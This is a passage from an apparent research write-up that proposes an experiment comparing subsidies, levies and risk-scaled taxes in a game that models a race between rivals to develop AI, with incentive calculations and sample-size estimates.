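A better experiment would compare payments of the same size. People may respond more strongly to losing money than to gaining it. *Can Small Incentives Have Large Effects?* (Homonoff, 2018) studied shoppers near Washington, DC. A 5-cent tax on disposable bags cut the share of customers who used them by 42 percentage points. In shops that offered a 5-cent bonus for bringing a reusable bag, 82 percent of customers used disposable bags, compared with 84 percent in shops that offered nothing. But almost everyone knew about the tax, while only about half knew about the bonus.

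*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, a review of 187 experimental results, found that rewards raised cooperation by 0.51 standard deviations on average and punishments by 0.70, but the difference was not significant. We therefore cannot assume that a levy would work better than an equal subsidy in an AI race.

The existing game would need only a few changes to test this. Researchers could keep the maximum risk at 10 percent and randomly assign pairs to one of four groups:

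- **No policy:** players follow the original rules.
- **Subsidy:** players receive 7 points for each safe move.
- **Levy:** players pay 7 points for each unsafe move.
- **Risk-scaled tax:** players pay up to 7 points for each unsafe move, depending on how dangerous it is.

At this risk level, any payment above about 6.2 points per round makes always playing safe more profitable than always playing unsafe, whatever the rival does. A second set of groups could use a payment of only 3 points per round, which is too small to have this effect.

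Testing the tax also requires a new kind of move. Every unsafe move in the original game adds the same risk, so a tax on risk would work almost exactly like a levy. If players could also choose a moderately unsafe move that advanced them 1.25 steps at half the usual risk, the tax on it would be 3.5 points, while the levy would still be 7. The experiment could then show whether a tax encourages players to choose the less risky of the two unsafe moves.

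The subsidy leaves players richer than the levy does, which could affect their choices. To check for this, researchers could give another levy group 7 extra points each round, so that its players end up with the same amounts as subsidized players. Any remaining difference in choices would then come from how the payment was presented.

A payment of 7 points might not deter a player from making just one unsafe move. When the maximum risk is 10 percent, a single unsafe move against an always-safe rival raises expected earnings by about 50 points, so a levy would have to exceed that amount to remove the temptation. A subsidy of the same size would cost about £9 for each careful player in an average race, more than four times the prize.

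The experiment would need many more participants than the original one, in which participants' shares of unsafe moves had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. If everyone chose independently, researchers would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two policies. Paired players influence each other, so researchers might need up to twice as many. They could then repeat the most informative comparisons with teams of managers, whose decisions might be closer to those of a company's board.
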